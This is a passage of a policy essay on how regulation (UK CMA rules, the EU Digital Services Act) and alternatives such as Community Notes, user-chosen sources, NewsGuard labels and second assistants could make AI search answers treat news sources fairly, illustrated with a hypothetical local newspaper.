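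This rule also requires Google to take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately in its AI answers, and to give readers a clear way to reach them. But a newspaper has no formal way to complain if an Overview attributes a false claim to it. The CMA thought a complaints system would be too onerous because Google indexes several billion websites. It pointed instead to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on AI answers, and to publishers' right to withdraw the affected pages. By withdrawing, the local newspaper would remove its own reporting on the incinerator from Google's answers.

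The regulator also dropped a plan to make Google publish measures of its answers' factual accuracy. It reasoned that readers couldn't have compared Google's figures with those of rivals, which weren't required to publish any. That objection is fair, but it is also a good reason to apply the rule to every company.

### AI products outside the British rules

The Gemini assistant is the most important Google product that the fair ranking rule leaves out. Press Gazette's *Google Search AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation* reports that the CMA found very few people using Gemini as they would a search engine. The owner of the Daily Mail objected that Google was using Gemini to extend its dominance of search into AI. The rule also leaves out the separate Google News app and website.

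Google (2025) agreed that Gemini should be left out, but complained that the regulator's plan to revisit the question relied on "unknown and unknowable criteria". The consumer group Which? also supported the exclusion for now, but warned in *Proposed SMS designation of Google Search* that Google might use its AI interfaces to get around its obligations. Although the publisher rule lets websites keep their search content out of Gemini, neither rule governs how Gemini ranks the remaining sources.

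### ChatGPT under European law

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission decided that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine, which will put OpenAI under the strictest rules in the Digital Services Act. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, calls this a first for an AI chatbot. As quoted by Pinsent Masons, the Act's definition covers services that can search "in principle, all websites" and return results "in any format", so a written answer can count as a search result.

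According to Slaughter and May (2026), OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must also reduce the risks it finds and undergo an independent audit each year. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Digital Services Act includes harm to media pluralism among these risks. They conclude that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility.

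The yearly audit is narrower than the kind described above because it only checks whether OpenAI has met its duties under the Act. An auditor could approve a thorough assessment of the risks to small newspapers without testing whether ChatGPT treats them fairly. Google Search came under the same rules in 2023, yet outsiders learned much of what they know about its ranking from a leak and court cases.

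Access for researchers may be more useful. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study the risks that the Act lists, subject to safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to the service's publicly accessible data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by diverting clicks from news sites. If OpenAI keeps suitable records, researchers could learn whether ChatGPT retrieved the local paper and passed over it, or never found it.

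It is unclear how far the designation covers answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* suggests that a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The stricter rules might therefore cover the resident's question about the incinerator only if ChatGPT ran a search to answer it, which Strauss and colleagues' data suggest it doesn't always do.

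This is a serious gap, because a model that answers from training alone relies on the source preferences it learned there. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) claims the power to investigate "any related system". But according to The Next Web, experts said in September that OpenAI's exact duties were hard to determine without the full text of the decision. Part of the problem is older than ChatGPT, since *Between Search and Platform* (2026) notes that the Act never assigned search engines to any of its three categories of intermediary service.

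| | UK fair ranking rule | UK publisher rule | EU's stricter duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | Covered | Covered | Covered as part of Google Search |
| Gemini assistant | Outside | Opt-out only | Not designated |
| ChatGPT with web search | Outside | Outside | Covered from about the start of 2027 |
| ChatGPT without web search | Outside | Outside | Unclear |
| Claude and Perplexity | Outside | Outside | Not designated |

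ChatGPT's stricter EU duties had almost certainly not begun by early December 2026, although sources disagree about the start date. The Commission's press release gives OpenAI four months, "by January 2027". PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) says the end of December, which is compatible because four months from 31 August is 31 December. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) and Politis' *EU Places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox Under Stricter DSA Rules* (2026) both give the end of November, but Politis also says four months, which doesn't fit. MLex summarised the official statement on the day it came out, so the error may have been in an early version of that statement.

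### The Digital Services Act's record

The Commission has started to impose large fines under the Act. PPC Land lists €120 million for X in December 2025, €200 million for the shopping site Temu in May 2026 and €550 million for AliExpress in July. None of these cases was about how a service ranks news. The Temu decision came two years after the Commission designated the company, and Verfassungsblog says investigations typically take 18 to 24 months. In January 2026 the Commission also opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems, which is closer to credibility ranking.

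Individual complaints have had less effect. Germany's regulator acted on 1.3% of the complaints it received in its first year under the Act. Some of the rest may have been weak or meant for another country's regulator, but the low rate suggests that a small publisher's complaint is unlikely to lead to action. Researchers have also had a slow start in Germany, where applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests for data by the end of 2025, though eight requests are too few to show whether the procedure works.

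### One newspaper, three legal systems

Suppose the local newspaper has published a careful report on the incinerator's missing permit. In February 2027 it notices that both AI Overviews and ChatGPT have stopped citing it.

If the town is in Britain, the newspaper's rights against Google depend on why the citations stopped. If a Google reviewer demoted the site, the paper can ask for reconsideration and expect an answer in about three weeks. If the cause was a change Google announced, the paper has to argue that the change is distorting a market, perhaps local news, and find 49 other publishers that also object. Google could then take up to nine weeks from the end of the rollout to send the CMA the details. By then the environmental regulator may have issued the permit.

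An audit could help the publishers make their case together. Suppose Overviews used to cite each of 50 local papers in 30% of answers about its town, and now cite them in 22%. A paper that collected 20 answers before the change and 20 after would expect its citations to fall from about six to four or five, too small a drop to prove anything. Together, the 50 papers would have 1,000 answers from each period, with about 300 citations before and 220 after. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on that eight-point fall would be about four points. The papers could show that Google's change had hurt local newspapers as a group, but not that it had treated any one of them unfairly.

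The paper has no such process if the cause was an everyday adjustment or something the model learned in training. It can write to the CMA, which collects feedback from outsiders, but it has no right to a decision on its case. The British ranking rules also give it no rights against ChatGPT.

In an EU country, the newspaper could complain about ChatGPT to its national regulator. The case would probably go to the Commission and the Irish regulator, because OpenAI's European headquarters is in Dublin. They could ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risk to local news, but the Act doesn't entitle the paper to a new ranking. People whose posts a social media platform removes or demotes can appeal to the platform, and then to an independent dispute body. Those rights come from the Act's provisions on online platforms, so they probably don't help a website that a search engine doesn't show.

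As The Next Web explains, calling ChatGPT a platform might have implied that its answers were other people's content, for which OpenAI wasn't liable. The Commission avoided that by calling it a search engine, but this probably left publishers without the appeal rules that apply to platforms.

In the United States, the newspaper has no comparable right to notice, reasons or an appeal. Google may reconsider a manual action, but only under its own policy. If the paper sued over its position in search results, Google could argue that a ranking is an opinion, as it did when it defeated Search King. Courts haven't settled whether an AI answer deserves the same protection. Publicity might work better, since Google acted within hours after the New York Times asked about J.C. Penney, but a small paper would first have to persuade a large one to look into its case. The British rule protects publishers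 anywhere in the world, but only in results shown to people in the UK, where a small-town American newspaper has hardly any readers.

### Objections to disclosure and supervision

Google argues that disclosure helps people manipulate its results, and the history of link selling partly supports this. The CMA accepted part of the argument and doesn't require Google to reveal information that could lead to manipulation. Google can also withhold commercial information whose release might significantly harm its legitimate interests. Google will initially decide what these exceptions cover, so they could include most of what a demoted newspaper wants to know.

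Secrecy protects the rankings less than Google suggests. The journalist who got Google's AI to call him a champion hot-dog eater did it with one blog post and no inside knowledge. Professional manipulators, unlike a local newspaper, have the resources to experiment until something works. AI companies could reasonably keep the exact weights secret and still publish how often an assistant cites small outlets, which factors it may not consider and when the rules change. Google gave two months' notice that it would start enforcing its recent policy against pages that hijack the browser's back button, even though advance notice gives spammers time to adapt.

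Critics can also argue that no ranking criteria are objective. If Google ranked every newspaper by how many other sites quote it, the local paper would still rank below national ones. Choosing to count quotations, rather than reporters who attended the council meeting, is a judgement about what makes a source credible. Some respondents asked the CMA to define "objective" by standards that outsiders could verify, but it replied that the word's plain meaning was clear enough.

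I think Grimmelmann would find this unconvincing, and rightly, since a court could hardly use the plain meaning to choose between those two tests.

The ban on particular reasons is much easier to apply. An auditor could compare newspapers that opted out of Google's AI with similar ones that didn't, and see whether those that opted out fell in ordinary search results. The rule is therefore likely to work better against favouritism and retaliation than against honest but poor judgements of credibility.

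Verfassungsblog cites estimates that compliance costs a single large platform $150 million to €260 million a year. Such costs could discourage a new ranker from growing, although the stricter European duties begin only at 45 million monthly users.

The most serious objection is that governments may misuse these powers. Verfassungsblog points out that the Commission, which enforces the Act's rules for the largest services, is also a political body. The United States has already banned some European officials involved in technology regulation from entering the country. The Commission could go easy on OpenAI to protect a trade deal, or punish it in a trade dispute. Media pluralism is also vague enough that officials could use it to demand more citations for outlets they like, much as the US Federal Trade Commission treated NewsGuard's journalistic standards as political.

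The British rule limits this danger. The CMA says it won't second-guess Google's policy objectives for a ranking change and will look only for ways to reduce harmful side effects. But if Google chose to favor national newspapers, the local paper would have few grounds for complaint under the rule.

Giving researchers access is less risky, because they can't fine a company or order it to cite anyone. They can also check the regulator's claims. If the Commission accused OpenAI of neglecting conservative or local newspapers, several independent teams could examine the same records and publish what they found. But they would need to get the data first, and most early applicants in Germany gave up.

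## Whether many rankers do better than a few

Auditors and regulators can make a company explain or correct its rankings, but the company still does the ranking. Fukuyama's middleware would let users choose someone else to do it. No large AI search system works that way yet, but parts of the idea are already available. Volunteers rate corrections on X, some search engines let users promote or block websites, NewsGuard puts its scores beside the sources in AI answers, and anyone can ask two companies' assistants the same question.

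### How Community Notes picks a note

X's Community Notes began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. It relies on bridging, which scores an item by whether people who usually disagree with each other approve of it.

A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate the note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's software fits a statistical model to all the ratings and gives the note a score. If the score is at least 0.40 and the note passes some further checks, everyone sees it under the post. The note's status can change for two weeks and then locks.

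Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model, which predicts how rater u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency.
- iₙ is the note's general helpfulness, and this is the score that has to reach 0.40.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

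The software estimates people's viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past. It isn't given anyone's politics, but its estimates line up closely with left and right, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

The software finds the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. This penalty is five times as large for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so the model attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can and counts mainly the rest as helpfulness.

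Suppose 40 people rate two notes. Thirty belong to one political camp, with a viewpoint of +1, and ten to the other, with −1. All are equally lenient, and the overall mean is 0.2. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on a note's score works like about nine extra ratings pulling it towards zero. With that figure, and a fifth of it for viewpoint, the two notes come out like this:

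| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Larger camp finds it helpful | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Smaller camp finds it helpful | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Total approval | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Shown to everyone | No | Yes |

A simple vote could not distinguish these notes. The model attributes most of the partisan note's popularity to its viewpoint, and predicts a rating of 0.94 from the larger camp and 0.10 from the smaller one. Ten more approvals from the larger camp would leave its score at 0.32, but ten more from the smaller camp would raise it to 0.51, and everyone would see the note.

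### What the volunteers get right and what they miss

The notes that appear are mostly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical professionals who checked notes about Covid-19 vaccines found about 97% of them entirely accurate. But in *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), an AI-based check disputed the correctness of 14.0% of the health notes that volunteers had rated helpful, usually because the cited source didn't support the note or the note misread or overgeneralised it. The AI checker may have been wrong in some of these cases, but volunteers who like a note may well rate it helpful without opening its source.

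Notes also affect what readers believe. In surveys that Wojcik and colleagues ran for Twitter, people who saw notes chosen by the model were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. In an earlier wave, Democrats found the model's choices about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simple supermajority vote, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. Vu and Saling (2026) found in *Trust the crowd* that crowdsourced and expert fact-checks both reduced people's confidence in misinformation, but their study had only 102 participants, too few to show that the two work equally well.

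Most misleading posts never get a visible note. Only 9% of proposed notes on X appear, on average 26 hours after the post, and Meta's version publishes 6%. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that users had asked Grok to check. Of the posts Grok judged false, 25.4% had a note disputing them, and the note was visible on 27.5% of these, so about 7% of all the posts Grok judged false carried a visible correction.

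The scoring formula explains some of the gap. Because of those nine extra ratings, a note with few real ratings needs almost unanimous support. Laprevotte's formula requires the average rating, after subtracting the mean, leniency and viewpoint, to be at least 0.40 × (1 + 9/k), where k is the number of ratings. That comes to 0.76 with ten ratings and 0.44 with a hundred. Of about 530,000 notes that failed only on their score, a third would have passed if they had received more ratings of the same quality. But 44% of the older notes in this group got no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

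Notes reduce sharing much less when they arrive late. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang et al., 2026) cites research in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts if a note arrived within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it arrived after about 48 hours. Professional fact-checkers aren't obviously faster. During the 2022 American midterm elections, their median article came out four days after the false story first appeared.

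### When AI writes the notes

X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, but volunteers still decide which ones appear. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of AI-written notes reached the public in the first seven months, compared with 8.9% of human ones. Neither kind clearly got a verdict faster. The median time to a verdict was about six hours from when the note was written, which is shorter than the 26-hour average partly because it excludes the time before then.

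Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Right-leaning raters also found the AI notes acceptable, but scored them only about 0.01 higher.

Note writing has meanwhile become concentrated. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, a single AI writer produced 52% of them. Miller and colleagues, who work for X's owner, built it on Grok models. It must follow the same rules as other AI writers, and its code is public. It also seems to have helped with coverage. The number of notes shown each day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived, and 42% of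 the posts with a visible note had notes only from AI.

The volunteers are still a real check on these systems, but they can only choose among the notes they are shown. If Grok overlooks a local source, they would have to notice the omission. Fewer people may do so, since Indicator also reports that the number of people writing notes each month has fallen by 8.4%. The AI writers depend on professionals too. R Street Institute found that they often cited Reuters, the BBC, the Associated Press and fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact.

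### Whether a group can capture the crowd

Someone can still gain control of a crowd of raters that has no owner. Simulations that Laprevotte cites suggest that 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Meta's Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) recommends excluding countries with a history of large disinformation networks from the expansion until Meta can show that its safeguards work.

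The Board also worries about societies that don't divide along one line. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X's model still places everyone on a single axis, to avoid reading too much into limited data. But a dispute between a council and its neighbours over an incinerator, for example, has little to do with left and right. Suppose a resident says that nobody has approved anything, and a note corrects them by quoting the headline "Council backs incinerator". The note is misleading because the incinerator still has no permit, but raters on the left and right who live elsewhere may all find it helpful, which would make it look like a bridging note. People who know about the permit would be a small minority in both camps.

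Volunteers may also stop disagreeing. Since September 2022, their right to write notes has depended on how often their ratings match the final outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the smaller camp's share of raters then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that controversial topics attracted relatively fewer notes. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint dropped from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers interpret this as conformity to the majority, but it might also mean that raters became fairer, which was the rule's purpose. The rule may not explain all of these changes, because Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and notes began appearing on the main feed in November.

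The best reply to the fear of capture is that X publishes the code and the ratings. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that outsiders can reproduce the system's decisions, which nobody can do with ChatGPT's choice of sources. Open data also lets researchers test improvements, and their results suggest a trade-off between speed and security. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as it was for five notes X has already published. Tested on past data, this rule added 35,945 notes and published a typical shared note about an hour sooner. It also reduced the share of targeted notes that one established account could block from 24.4% to 5.6%. But it increased the share of targeted notes that five accounts working together could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%.

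### Asking the public about outlets

Community Notes would be hard to apply directly to AI answers. Thousands of people see the same post, so hundreds can rate a note on it, but an assistant may write an answer for one person and never repeat it. A crowd could instead rate the outlets that assistants cite.

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in 2019 by asking about 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sources. The sources were mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites and sites that published fabricated stories. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets much less than Democrats did, but people in both parties trusted them more than the hyperpartisan or fabricated news sites.

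Much of the 0.90 correlation, which is higher than any the language models achieved on thousands of sites, comes from easy cases. Nieman Lab notes that the public and the fact-checkers agreed mainly because both gave very low scores to the hyperpartisan and fabricated sites. They disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. These ratings would therefore be less useful than the correlation suggests to an assistant that seldom cites fabricated news.

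Small outlets would have particular reason to object. When Pennycook and Rand left out the ratings of people who didn't know a source, the crowd became much worse at telling good sources from bad, because much of its success had come from distrusting unfamiliar names. This works fairly well for national news, where an outlet nobody has heard of may well be fake, but it would count against an honest local newspaper everywhere but its own town. Asking only local people would help, if enough of them replied.

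### Letting people set their own sources

Some search engines already let users change the ranking. Brave, which has its own index of the web, offers Goggles, short files of rules that anyone can write and share to raise, lower or remove chosen sites. Kagi, a subscription search engine, lets each user block a site, move it up or down, or pin it to the top. Google's preferred sources feature, which started in the United States and India in August 2025, shows users more articles from outlets they have picked when those outlets cover the story they searched for.

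These controls have an advantage over telling an assistant which sources to favour, because a model can't be influenced by a page that the search engine removed before the model saw it. The models Khan and colleagues tested largely kept their source preferences even when instructed to set them aside. Promoting a site is less certain to work, since the model may read the promoted page and still give it little weight. Khan and colleagues recommend letting users adjust or override a model's preferences.

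Few people seem to use the more powerful tools. Kagi had only tens of thousands of paying members in 2025. In December 2025, Google said that people had picked nearly 90,000 different sources and that they clicked through to a site twice as often after picking it. But the number of sources doesn't show how many people picked them, and people who picked an outlet probably liked it already.

Yang found no sign that people preferred an AI answer because of the politics of the news it cited. Critics of middleware fear that people will choose sources that confirm what they believe, and enthusiasts may do so. But if most people hardly notice the sources, they are more likely to leave the settings alone. The company would then keep its power over nearly everyone, and could answer complaints by saying that users can change the settings.

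Goggles offer a partial answer because many people can use rules that one person wrote. A group of librarians could publish a set that favours official records, and the resident would only need to switch it on. The rules still couldn't recover council minutes missing from Brave's index. Kagi has a similar limit because it gets some of its results from other search companies.

### Labels beside the answer

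On 12 May 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced that its reliability ratings "Now Appear in ChatGPT and Gemini Responses". OpenAI and Google have not adopted the ratings, which appear only through NewsGuard's paid browser extension. Because the ratings are independent of the AI companies, those companies can't easily drop an unwelcome one the way Meta dropped its fact-checkers. But readers who don't subscribe never see the ratings.

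There is some need for help judging credibility. In a Pew Research Center survey, only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots said they found it easy to tell what was true. It is unproven whether a score beside a link would help them. The experiments in which fact-checkers' labels reduced belief tested labels on specific false claims, not on whole outlets.

A less centralised approach is to publish a standard that many organisations can apply. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, set up the Journalism Trust Initiative on this model. An outlet discloses its ownership, its funding and how it edits and corrects its work, and an independent auditor can then certify it. Because the standard covers procedures rather than opinions, it should be easier to defend in a political dispute, although the American order on Omnicom treated even journalistic standards as a viewpoint. Certification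 shows that a newspaper has a corrections policy, but not that its report on the incinerator is right. The work of getting certified may also put off a newspaper with two reporters.

Several labels would be better than one if they made different mistakes, though the raters that Lin and colleagues compared may make some of the same ones. The practical benefit of a label to a reader is that a named organisation issues it and publishes its reasons, so a publisher can reply.

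NewsGuard became a ranker itself in June 2026, when it launched a chatbot that answers only from 12,000 publishers its journalists have vetted and pays the ones it cites. The chatbot competes with the big assistants, on terms that publishers will probably like. But NewsGuard also tests other firms' chatbots for false claims, and now that it sells a rival product, other groups should repeat its tests. A residents' campaign that NewsGuard has never vetted would be missing from all of the chatbot's answers.

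### Asking a second assistant

People can get a second opinion without a new institution, but that opinion may or may not be independent. Models from different companies have similar source preferences, though their products cite different outlets.

Both findings can be true because an assistant's preferences only partly determine which pages it cites. Companies also differ in their search indexes, the publishers they license, which websites block their crawlers, and how they rewrite questions. A second assistant will therefore often find new pages, but it may judge them much as the first would.

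How much asking a second assistant helps depends on what went wrong with the first. If ChatGPT missed the council's minutes because its search provider hadn't indexed them, Gemini might find them. If both assistants read the campaign's page and gave it little weight because few other sites quote it, asking Gemini would only make the resident more confident in the same mistake. If the council's server blocks every AI crawler, asking more assistants won't help.

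Models sometimes disagree about sources, mostly in doubtful cases. Loru and colleagues found that, among outlets Media Bias/Fact Check rates as medium credibility, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable, compared with 66% for Llama 3.1 and 52% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When assistants disagree, a reader has good reason to open the sources. Agreement is less informative, because assistants that make the same mistake also agree.

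Few people will put every question to more than one model, but software could do it for them and report only the disagreements. This would take extra computing for each question. It would also work better if at least one of the models had been trained on different material, but companies that all train on the same web have little reason to build such a model.

### Choosing between them

| | Accuracy | Independence | Cost | Ease of correction |
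|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | High for the notes shown, but most false posts have none | Many raters, but a few AI accounts write half the visible notes | Free to readers, paid for in volunteers' time | Volunteers can change a note's status for two weeks |
| User-set sources | Depends on the user's choices | Limited to the search engine's index | Some effort, and a subscription for Kagi | Instant, but only for that user |
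| Outside labels | Good on notorious sites, weak on small ones | Separate from the AI company, but raters share criteria | Staff to rate each outlet, and often a fee for readers | A named rater can reconsider |
| Several assistants | Untested where sources conflict | Different citations, similar preferences | A few minutes or extra computing | Each company has to fix its own system |

Community Notes has by far the best evidence behind it, but nearly all of it is about posts on one platform. Researchers could compare the approaches directly with the same kind of settled local disputes as in a test of models' source preferences, but they would ask people, rather than AI systems, what had happened. One group would have only an AI assistant. Other groups would also have scores for each outlet from a politically balanced crowd, sources they had chosen themselves, NewsGuard's labels, or a second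 company's assistant.

Another group should ask the same assistant the question twice. Without this group, a good result among people who also asked a second company's assistant might only show that people do better when they read two answers. If both groups did equally well, diversity among providers would have added nothing.

Suppose 60% of people get the answer right with one assistant, and a remedy raises this to 70%. If each person answered one question, detecting that difference reliably would take about 350 people per group, or 2,100 across all six groups. The researchers would again have to report results separately for the disputes in which officials turned out to be wrong.

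They would then need to offer each tool to the public for several months and count how many people still use it. If labels prevented ten of every 100 mistakes among their users but only 3% of people installed them, they would prevent 0.3 mistakes per 100 overall. Crowd ratings built into the assistant for everyone would do more even if they prevented only two in 100, but the AI company would have to agree to add them and could later remove them.
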